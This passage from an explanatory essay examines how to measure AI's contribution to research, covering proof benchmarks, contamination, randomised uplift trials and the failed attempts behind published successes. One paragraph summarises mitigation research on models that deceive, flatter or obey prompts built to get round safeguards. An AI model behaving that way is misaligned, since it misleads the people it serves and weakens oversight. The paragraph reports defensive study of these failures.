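| October 2026 | The organisers | Two or three referees per answer | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |

ProofCouncil is a harness built by an academic team, mostly around OpenAI's models. The organisers also tested those models without it, so the later rounds give a rough idea of what a harness adds. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five questions for $117 and ProofCouncil solved seven for about $3,200. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. Some of the difference comes from how the designers organised the mathematical work, and some comes from the larger budget. ProofCouncil's June budget would have paid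 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to attempt the whole set 27 times, and running those attempts would help to separate the two effects.

First Proof is good evidence that AI systems can now prove many research-level statements without human help once they have the question. But its scores are imprecise. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. In the last two rounds, each system had only one attempt per question, so a failure is weak evidence about whether it would succeed if given twenty attempts. First Proof also didn't test the systems with human help, so it can't measure how much that help would have added.

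### Varying the help on purpose

Other experiments give the AI different amounts of help with the same task. In 2025 Zhao, Magka and colleagues published *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, based on a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. An agent receives the program behind one record and has to match the speed of the next record. It gets either no hint or a description of the improvement, written as pseudocode (an outline of the program), a paragraph of prose or a short paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers.

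Without hints, no agent recovered more than about a fifth of the speed-up. With hints, the best recovered more, but still less than half. An agent that fails even with the pseudocode already has the idea, so its trouble must lie in turning that idea into a working program. The agents date from the first half of 2025, and today's agents program much better, so the numbers are out of date, but the design is still useful.

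Agent Laboratory, another system from 2025, takes a research idea through a literature review, experiments and a written report. Schmidgall and colleagues ran it both autonomously and in a guided mode, where a person comments after each stage. Reviewers gave the guided reports an overall score of about 4.4 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous ones. But the comments could do anything from correcting a mistake to proposing a new hypothesis, and a person who was unsatisfied with a stage could make the agent repeat it, which gave it extra computation. The comparison is evidence that guidance as a whole improved the reports, but it doesn't show which part of the guidance did so.

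A newer experiment compares ideas from AI agents with ideas from human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying prompts designed to get round safeguards. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods could outperform the researchers' ideas. The agents' methods also carried over to a test they had not been developed on, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large, so it is less likely that they merely exploited quirks of the original test.

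This is strong evidence that agents can do well at such tasks without a human expert supplying the method, but weaker evidence that their ideas are better on average than the researchers'. Each researcher offered a single idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the comparison used the agents' best methods. People had also decided which failures to work on. An experiment could measure what a human idea adds to an agent's work by giving the researchers' ideas to some agents and comparing them with agents given none.

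### Reproducing an unpublished discovery in biology

Mathematicians can write new questions for a test, but experimental discoveries take years. Researchers can instead check whether an AI system reaches the same conclusion as scientists who have made a discovery but not yet published it. The most famous case involves AI co-scientist, a group of agents that Google introduced in February 2025. The agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank those that remain.

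José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and usually a tail that gets the DNA into a cell. One family of these DNA elements makes its own shells but no tails. The puzzle was how nearly identical elements had ended up in different species of bacteria, since a given phage normally infects only a narrow range of hosts. The group had found that the shells can pick up tails from phages that infect various species, and each kind of tail lets the elements enter new hosts.

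After a project that had taken about ten years, the researchers gave AI co-scientist a short description of the problem without their answer. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements widen their range by combining with the tails of different phages.

New Scientist then reported that the material supplied to the system included a 2023 paper by the same group, which had established that these elements take phage tails. The researchers believed then that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The system therefore had only to drop this assumption, a much smaller step than working out the mechanism from nothing. New Scientist suggested that the system may simply have missed the assumption. Penadés replied that the pieces were all published but scattered, and that the system had put them together.

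Both accounts can be true. The earlier paper made the answer easier to reach, but people who knew that paper very well had not seen the answer immediately. The wording of the question probably helped too, because someone who asks how an element gets into many species has already noticed the important fact. Ablation could measure how much each clue helped by running the system many times with and without the 2023 paper, and with and without the remark about different species, and counting how often the tail hypothesis came first. Giving the same page to microbiologists outside the group would show how hard the step is for people.

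Comparing two days with ten years is misleading in any case, because the ten years included the experiments researchers used to discover the elements and show that the hypothesis was true. AI co-scientist did none of those experiments.

### The choice of question

Ablation can remove almost all human input except the question, because an agent with no question has nothing to attempt. First Proof's organisers acknowledge this limit in the second round, where Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find good conjectures and definitions.

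The wording of a question can also reveal part of its answer. The second round asked systems to prove that the square root of 3 is the smallest possible value of a certain ratio, up to an arbitrarily small margin. This gave the systems a number that whoever first solved the problem had to discover. Another question asked whether a certain space can be shrunk to a point, without saying which answer was right. The mathematicians who posed it had spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger property than they had already established, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Telling the AI systems to disprove the statement would have spared the systems that detour. On a logic question that also left the answer open, one system spent its effort trying to prove the wrong answer. Ablation can measure this help by comparing how systems do when told to "prove this" and when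 told to "prove or disprove this".

The success rate also applies to an unusual group of questions. The organisers accepted only questions with a known proof of at most eight pages, so every system was working on something it could in principle finish, which makes the questions easier than open problems in general. They also tried the candidates on several models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten in the final set, so the ten are harder than questions that mathematicians run into every day.

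Drawing the questions at random can reduce the influence of selection. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of open mathematical conjectures. This prevents anyone from picking the problems that suit the AI, but human mathematicians still formulated every conjecture, so the results can't show whether an AI could have thought of one.

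### Answers the AI may already have seen

Ablation also can't remove what the model learned in training. If the training data included a published solution, a run without hints may still contain all the human help it needs. Researchers call this contamination. In their longer paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues describe a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1980 and that a public database listed as open. Aletheia solved it, but the problem turned out to be almost identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students. The team left it out of its list of results. A model can also find a published solution by searching during the run. Of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia answered correctly as intended, 9 already had solutions in the literature, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*.

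An unpublished question has no published answer for an AI to copy, but a published proof of a similar result may be enough to solve it. The question about the square root of 3 came from the mathematician Richard Schwartz, who had recently published a proof of the corresponding fact about paper Möbius bands after working on it on and off for about four years. He changed the setting so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, while one who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

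Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof to the new setting. Some of their answers even kept his labels for the points in the diagram, and two of the three did not cite his paper. Recognising that the old proof applied and translating it correctly is real mathematical work, but the central idea was Schwartz's. A test that records only whether people helped during the run would give the AI all the credit.

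Researchers have several ways to limit contamination. First Proof's contributors agreed not to discuss their questions with AI systems except through services that do not keep the conversation. In the first round, Google could retain the test conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty. *PACE* (2026) describes 51 tasks in which an agent reconstructs proofs from published papers. The agent can search the literature, but only for versions released before a cut-off date. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reran the third First Proof round after the solutions were public, but kept its agents offline and withheld the contributors' descriptions of the answers. A second language model then compared the agents' conclusions with the published ones, which is a much weaker check than having referees read the proofs.

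None of these measures can remove the answer from a model that was trained on it. Mara could rerun her project fairly only with a model trained before her paper appeared, and the company that owns that model may have withdrawn it by the time she tries. Ablations are therefore easiest to do while a project is still under way.

This is a serious difficulty for a proposal in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026). The mathematician Qi Guo wants to subtract from a paper's human credit every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. What remains might include the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Mara's advice to count cuts would earn credit only if the agent kept failing without it. But a tool released a year later may have been trained on her paper, and would then reproduce the cuts without help. Guo's rule would need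 to specify a tool from before publication, or Mara would lose credit because other people had learned from her work.

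## Randomised trials with and without AI

Most randomised trials give some people an AI system, have others work without one, and compare the results. This is the reverse of ablation, which removes a person's help and keeps the AI. AI policy researchers call these trials human uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this name a misnomer because access to AI does not always improve people's performance.

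Random assignment can separate the effect of using AI from people's reasons for using it, which ordinary comparisons can't do. Suppose Mara finds that, of her last forty questions, the ones she gave to the agent took longer than the ones she did by hand. The agent may have slowed her down, or she may have turned to it only when she was stuck. If she had tossed a coin for each question, the hard ones would have been as likely to go to the agent as to be done by hand, and a large difference in average time would very probably come from the agent.

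Researchers can randomise access to AI by task or by person. Randomising by task compares people with themselves, so differences in skill matter less and the trial needs fewer people. But a participant may learn a trick from the agent on one task and use it on a later task without the agent, which makes the agent look less useful than it was. Randomising by person avoids this, but the comparison is noisier.

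### Two groups or three

In the earlier example, Mara's chance of settling a question was 0.2 alone and 0.8 with the agent. A trial with many people like her would show that access to the agent raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. The result would be the same whether the agent alone could settle none of the questions, so that every success required a person, or 80 per cent of them, so that the people added nothing.

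A trial with two groups estimates the effect of adding AI to a human. It doesn't measure what the AI could do alone or the AI's share of the credit. Calculating that share as a Shapley value, for example, also requires knowing how the AI performs by itself.

Chan and colleagues recommend a third group in which the AI works alone. The three groups allow four comparisons, shown here with Mara's numbers and the agent's solo chance of 0.3.

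| Comparison | What it estimates | Mara's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both together, minus human only | What access to AI adds to a person | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Both together, minus AI only | What a person adds to the AI | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| AI only, minus human only | Which does better alone | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Both together, minus the better of the two alone | Whether teaming up beats picking one | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

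Chan and colleagues want the mixed teams to follow rules set in advance, because what people add depends on what they are allowed to do. The rules might let people review the AI's output, redirect the AI, supply context or take over parts of the task.

Adding an AI-only group usually costs little once researchers have a human baseline. Skilled participants are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled they are, so one year's trial is hard to compare with the next. Companies may also be reluctant to publish the results. Chan and colleagues note that a win for mixed teams could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while a win for AI alone could alarm the public about jobs.

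Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came close to the three-group design with Project Fetch. It randomly assigned teams of employees to work with or without Claude on getting a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The steps included connecting to the dog's sensors, tracking its path and writing a program to spot the ball. Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 do a subset of the steps alone, leaving out those that needed a person to operate a controller. There were only three solo runs, and because they came later, comparing them with the teams mixes the effect of removing people with the effect of any change in the model.

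Comparing three groups still measures everything a person does as a single contribution. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) describes experiments that separate steering from selection in vibe coding, which means making software by telling a model what one wants. In some conditions a person writes the instructions and GPT-5 selects among the results, and in others they swap roles. Some further conditions mix people and AI in both roles, with people doing 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and others limit GPT-5's instructions to 10, 20 or 30 words. A similar design for Mara's project would compare her hint with one written by an AI, and her choice between the two finished proofs with an AI's choice.

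### How pairs compare with their better member

Few experiments measure how the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI, and only 171 allowed a comparison with the AI alone.

Each result is expressed as a standardised difference, g, so that experiments with different scores can be combined. g is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a small correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

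An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern in 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. Humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is unlikely to be specific to one generation of AI.

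These results do not show that people should leave AI to work alone whenever it is better. More than 90 per cent of the variation among the newer results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Teams whose members handled different parts of a task tended to do better, although this is only a correlation. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because it picks the better partner after seeing the scores, and whoever scores higher alone is more likely to have been lucky.

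AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 meta-analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They excluded preprints, which probably leaves out many experiments with recent models. Their search began with reviews of AI in education, software engineering, creativity, medicine and workplace productivity. The results are therefore indirect evidence about research projects, where the right answer may be unknown and the work can take months.

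### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of AI in skilled technical work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines. They reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes another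 developer asked for in review.

Writing down the tasks before the coin toss avoids a problem with some earlier studies, which counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can increase both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Other experiments gave everyone the same artificial task. In one, AI made programmers 56 per cent faster at writing a basic web server, but Becker and colleagues point out that AI models have probably seen many such programs in training.

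Over 246 tasks, the programmers' average time was 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI than when they were not. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with it. A programmer who knew the task had taken 119 minutes, and believed this was a 20 per cent saving, must have thought it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, about half as long again as it really would have.

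Mara's figure of 400 hours for proving the cable theorem by hand is a guess of the same kind. If she overestimates by as much as the programmers did, the true figure is about 270 hours, and her uplift in working hours falls from 20 to about 13. People make the same kind of guess when they answer surveys about how much AI speeds them up.

The slowdown itself is harder to generalise. The programmers worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code and had very high standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that better models wouldn't help in the same setting.

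*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeating the trial in other settings might show. If the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics, 95 per cent of the repeated trials would have results between a 55 per cent cut in time and a 193 per cent increase. The probability of a slowdown would be between 66 and 79 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on the amount of variation assumed, which is borrowed from other fields, but they are a good reason not to treat the trial's 19 per cent slowdown as a general fact about AI, even about AI in early 2025.

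Much better models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date. Programmers may well still make the same misjudgement, because guessing how long a task would have taken without AI doesn't get easier as the AI improves. It may get harder, because people have less recent experience of working without AI.

### Why the next trial failed to give a clear answer

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, working on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The results below show the change in time taken when AI was allowed, so a negative number means AI saved time.

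| Group | Change in time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the late-2025 estimates mean that AI had begun to save the returning programmers time and made little difference to the new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

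The main reason is that programmers increasingly refused to work without AI, which the study required for about half their tasks. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. The people who expected most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study.

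Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said in a survey that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47 per cent. If the programmer withholds the tenth, the other nine take 18 hours either way and the trial shows no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

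Some programmers also submitted tasks and then didn't finish them when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would cover mainly the easier ones, which would again make AI look less useful.

Working time was also difficult to measure. Programmers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how much time they had spent on each task. Counting the whole wait would make AI look too slow, but counting only the minutes spent typing instructions might leave out the time spent thinking about the agent's work. Some programmers also said that the quality of their finished code, or the number of tests they wrote for it, differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the hours recorded with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

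METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved. The refusals show that many programmers would rather give up $50 an hour than work without AI, but not how much faster AI makes them, because the programmers in the first trial had also believed that AI was saving them time.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

A group working without AI has become hard to recruit and may also be a poor baseline. *Cyborg evals* argues that most software engineers depend so heavily on AI that they are slower without it than they used to be. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 takes them 20 without AI today. If the task takes 5 hours with AI, the uplift is 4x compared with today's engineers working without AI, but only 1.6x compared with those of 2024. The 4x is how many times longer the task would take if the AI stopped working tomorrow, while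 the 1.6x is closer to what AI has added since people started using it.

One could estimate the no-AI times instead of running a no-AI group. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating how long a set of programming tasks would have taken an engineer in 2022, then measuring how long they take with the latest AI. With 50 tasks that average an hour with AI, this would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model. That is cheap, but the no-AI times are guesses, and METR's first trial is a reason to distrust such guesses.

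Researchers can also give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach from November 2026. Participants received either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. All of them had to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time, not counting time the AI ran unattended. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

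This design fixes several problems in METR's late-2025 trial. Nobody has to work without AI, which removes a major reason to refuse to take part, and participants don't choose their tasks, so they can't withhold any. Comparing performance after a fixed number of hours also avoids the problem of unequal quality, as long as the script's running time captures what matters. Counting only active human time gives a clear rule for the hours when an agent works while its user does something else.

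However, the 1.8 compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, so it does not show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. If people using Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people working alone, those using Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people working alone. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, they would be 1.8 times as fast. Multiplying the speed-ups like this assumes that both comparisons use the same task and the same standard of performance, so combining results from different trials could easily give the wrong answer.

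Active human time leaves out the AI's own work. A model that reaches a result with four hours of human attention and an hour of computation gets the same score as one that needs four hours of attention and a week of computation. This is the right measure if people's attention is the scarce resource, but a company short of computing power would also want to know the computation time.

The pilot comes closer to AI research than METR's earlier trials, since making training code faster is part of AI researchers' work. But it is a single task with a goal chosen in advance and a score a computer can measure, and AI agents tend to be good at tasks like that. The participants didn't have to decide whether a faster script was worth having. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports, and the 1.8 is best treated as a rough first estimate. The pilot does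 show that researchers can still run a randomised trial when nobody wants to work without AI.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers can still find people willing and able to work without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

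This trial measures what people do at the bench, which is much closer to experimental research than answering questions about biology. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a useful effect. With 153 people split evenly between two groups, and about half of them succeeding, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates would extend about 16 percentage points either way. If AI raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, a trial of this size would usually not produce a significant result.

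The participants were also novices, so the trial can't show how much AI helps an experienced biologist. A novice may need help handling equipment, which is hard to give in text, while an expert may want help choosing the next experiment. A trial with set tasks doesn't measure help with that choice.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025, many of them on biology. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Fifteen were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to an AI model. Three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

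Unlike a drug, an AI treatment may change during the trial. A company can update its model or tighten its safety filters halfway through, so people who join late test a different system. Paskov and colleagues list fixed, dated versions of models as one remedy. The comparison group can change too, because AI is now built into ordinary software and people may use it without meaning to. In METR's first trial, the search engines that programmers could use when AI was off limits were sometimes powered by AI.

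Keeping the model version fixed during a trial solves only part of this problem. By the time a long trial ends, its model may be obsolete, and people may have become better at using AI. A trial lasting a few days can test a current model, but it can't follow a project from a vague question to a published result.

Measuring AI's effect on rare discoveries would require much larger trials. Suppose AI raised a researcher's chance of a major result in any given month from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. This fivefold improvement could transform a field, but a trial would need about 2,900 months of work in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That is roughly 240 researchers working for a year with AI and another 240 without it.

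## Counting the failed attempts behind a published success

A rare success is hard to detect in a trial, but anyone who can make enough attempts can produce one. An AI that succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100). If its owner publishes the success and deletes the failures, the AI looks far more reliable than it is. To judge its reliability, readers need the full number of attempts or problems behind the reported successes.

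### Many attempts or many problems

Mara could have the agent attempt the cable question 100 times, or attempt 100 different questions once each. If it solves the cable question twice, she knows that it can do so without her, in roughly 50 attempts per proof. If it solves two of the 100 different questions, she knows that it can solve those two at least some of the time, but she knows very little about the other 98, because one failure is weak evidence.

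The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2 per cent, pass@1 is 2 per cent, pass@10 is 18 per cent and pass@100 is 87 per cent.

In practice p is unknown. Researchers make n attempts, count c successes, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n would include a success:

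1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is 45 per cent. Putting p = 2/20 into the simpler formula gives 41 per cent. The simpler formula's estimate is too low on average, because underestimating p raises the estimated probability of five failures more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

An average success rate over many problems isn't enough to work out pass@k. One agent might have a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another always solves two of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, both solve two on average. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves about 87 and the second still solves two. More computing power could therefore replace Mara's hints for the first agent but not for the second, and readers can't tell which agent they are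 looking at if a release reports only "2 out of 100".

### Who picks the winner

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can find the correct answer among the 100. Suppose the agent writes 100 proofs of Mara's theorem, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right. If the proofs are in Lean, the proof checker rejects the wrong ones. If Mara pays $5 for the computation in each attempt, a correct proof costs her about $250 on average.

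If the proofs are in ordinary prose, somebody has to read them. A person who picked one at random would get a correct proof 2 per cent of the time. An expert who never made a mistake would get one 87 per cent of the time, because she would fail only if all 100 were wrong. Her judgement adds 85 percentage points to the chance of getting a correct proof, which is more than Mara's presence added in the earlier example, although the expert hasn't written any of the proof. Selection is therefore a human contribution when an expert has to do it, but it takes computing power instead when a proof checker or an automatic score picks the proof.

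Many real cases fall between the two. Often a second language model does the first round of reading. If it accepts every correct proof but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones, it would typically pass two good proofs and about five bad ones out of 100. A random pick from those would be right 29 per cent of the time, so the expert still contributes a lot, but less than she did when she read all 100.

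People also write the programs that score answers automatically. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, limited to those where a program can check a proposed solution. People had to decide what each program should accept, but they did so before seeing any answers, and checking more attempts takes no more of their time. That work is better counted as part of setting the question, and so as steering.

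A published result can have a Lean proof even if Lean wasn't used to select it from the failed attempts. For the ten results it announced in August 2026, OpenAI reports that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that the model formalised the arguments afterwards. By then, a person or another program had already decided which arguments were worth writing up. Formalising arguments before selecting them can take a lot of work. The AI's proof of the unit-distance result ran to 18 pages, and a later effort to formalise it took 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. Few teams would put that much work into checking a hundred proofs that are mostly wrong.

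At the other extreme, Mara chose the shorter of two correct proofs. Her choice made the paper easier to read but didn't affect whether the problem was solved, because either proof would have established the theorem.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind has published unusually complete counts for one project. In December 2025, it gave its agent Aletheia all 700 problems then marked "open" in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) emphasises how many answers failed as well as how many succeeded, as Terence Tao had advised.

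| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, January 2026 count | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new, March 2026 count | 4 | 0.6% |

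Aletheia's verifier, a language model that checks each proof for errors, filtered the answers first. The team could not have read answers to all 700 problems, so the later rows leave out any correct proof that the verifier rejected.

Mathematicians then reviewed the 212 answers. Most were not specialists in the problem they were reading, and they risked some misjudgements by working fast to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts. Twelve answers could not be graded clearly, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Aletheia's verifier had approved all 200, so someone relying on it alone would have been wrong more than two thirds of the time.

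Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own text had left out a condition, which made the question too easy. More often a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia, which had not received the website's list of conventions, used the wrong one. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, and a proof checker would have accepted a formal version of the proof. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

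The longest and hardest step was checking whether each solution answered the intended question and whether anyone had already published it. The label "open" is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. As Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database listed as open. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, some OpenAI researchers had presented this sort of finding as a mathematical breakthrough, and a vice-president later deleted his post about it.

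At one point the Google DeepMind team believed it had nine new solutions. By publication it had five, and in March Feng and colleagues moved one more to the list of rediscoveries. None of these changes came from a mathematical error. The team calls its classification an upper bound on novelty, since further searching can only lower the count.

By the March count, Aletheia had located existing solutions in the literature for five of the 13 problems and worked out solutions to four others that people later found in print. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one of the four, problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had answered Erdős's question. The team read Aletheia's logs to make sure it hadn't copied these solutions during the run, but could not rule out that it had picked them up in training, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".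 Aletheia may well have done the reasoning for these rediscoveries, but its counterfactual contribution to mathematics is close to zero because the solutions were already in print. Locating a forgotten solution adds no new theorem either, but it is useful scholarship because nobody else needs to work on the problem.

The team's experts judged that none of the four remaining solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students who know the literature. The best, a solution to problem 1051, did lead to a paper after people and AI generalised it together.

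This project's success rate could accurately be given as 31.5 per cent (correct answers among those graded), 6.5 per cent (correct answers to the problem as intended, among those graded), 1.9 per cent or 0.6 per cent. The two higher figures leave out the 488 problems on which Aletheia returned no answer that passed its own checks. Leaving them out is reasonable for deciding how far to believe an answer from Aletheia, but it overstates the chance that Aletheia will solve a given problem.

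Successes chosen this way also make a poor test set. Feng and colleagues ran Gemini Deep Think, which has the same underlying model as Aletheia but not its harness, on the 13 problems. It solved 8 while using about twice as much computation per problem. This comparison may exaggerate the harness's benefit, because the 13 problems are on the list only because Aletheia happened to solve them. Aletheia might miss some of them on a second try, and Deep Think might solve some of the 687 that Aletheia didn't. Running both systems again on a random sample of the 700 would be fairer.

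The same caution applies to Aletheia's calculation in arithmetic geometry, completed "without any human intervention". It grew out of a wider effort to test AI on research-level problems, and Feng and colleagues write that the AI made no progress by itself on most of them. They add that knowing where an AI is likely to succeed may currently be important for finding successes like this one. If so, a mathematician's sense of which problems to try contributed to the paper, even though nobody intervened once the calculation had begun.

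### What OpenAI disclosed about its 722 manuscripts

OpenAI disclosed much less in its earlier announcements. In the passage that eWeek quotes about the unit-distance proof, the company says it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but doesn't say how many. When the ten results came out in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that there was no information on how many attempted problems had gone unsolved. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a blogger's report of a rumour in San Francisco that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results, a success rate of about 2 per cent.

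This is hearsay, but it shows how much the missing number could matter. OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. If there were 500 problems and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole search would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. Failures could easily cost more than successes, since an agent that finds nothing may keep running until it reaches its limit.

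For the October release, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had posed, which was about 4,000. The 722 manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9.3 per cent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9 per cent of the 4,000. It solved special cases of another 27 per cent of the 372. Leech and colleagues find the rate astonishing for major open problems, though well short of the 45 per cent OpenAI announced earlier. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because they may come from lists of very different difficulty.

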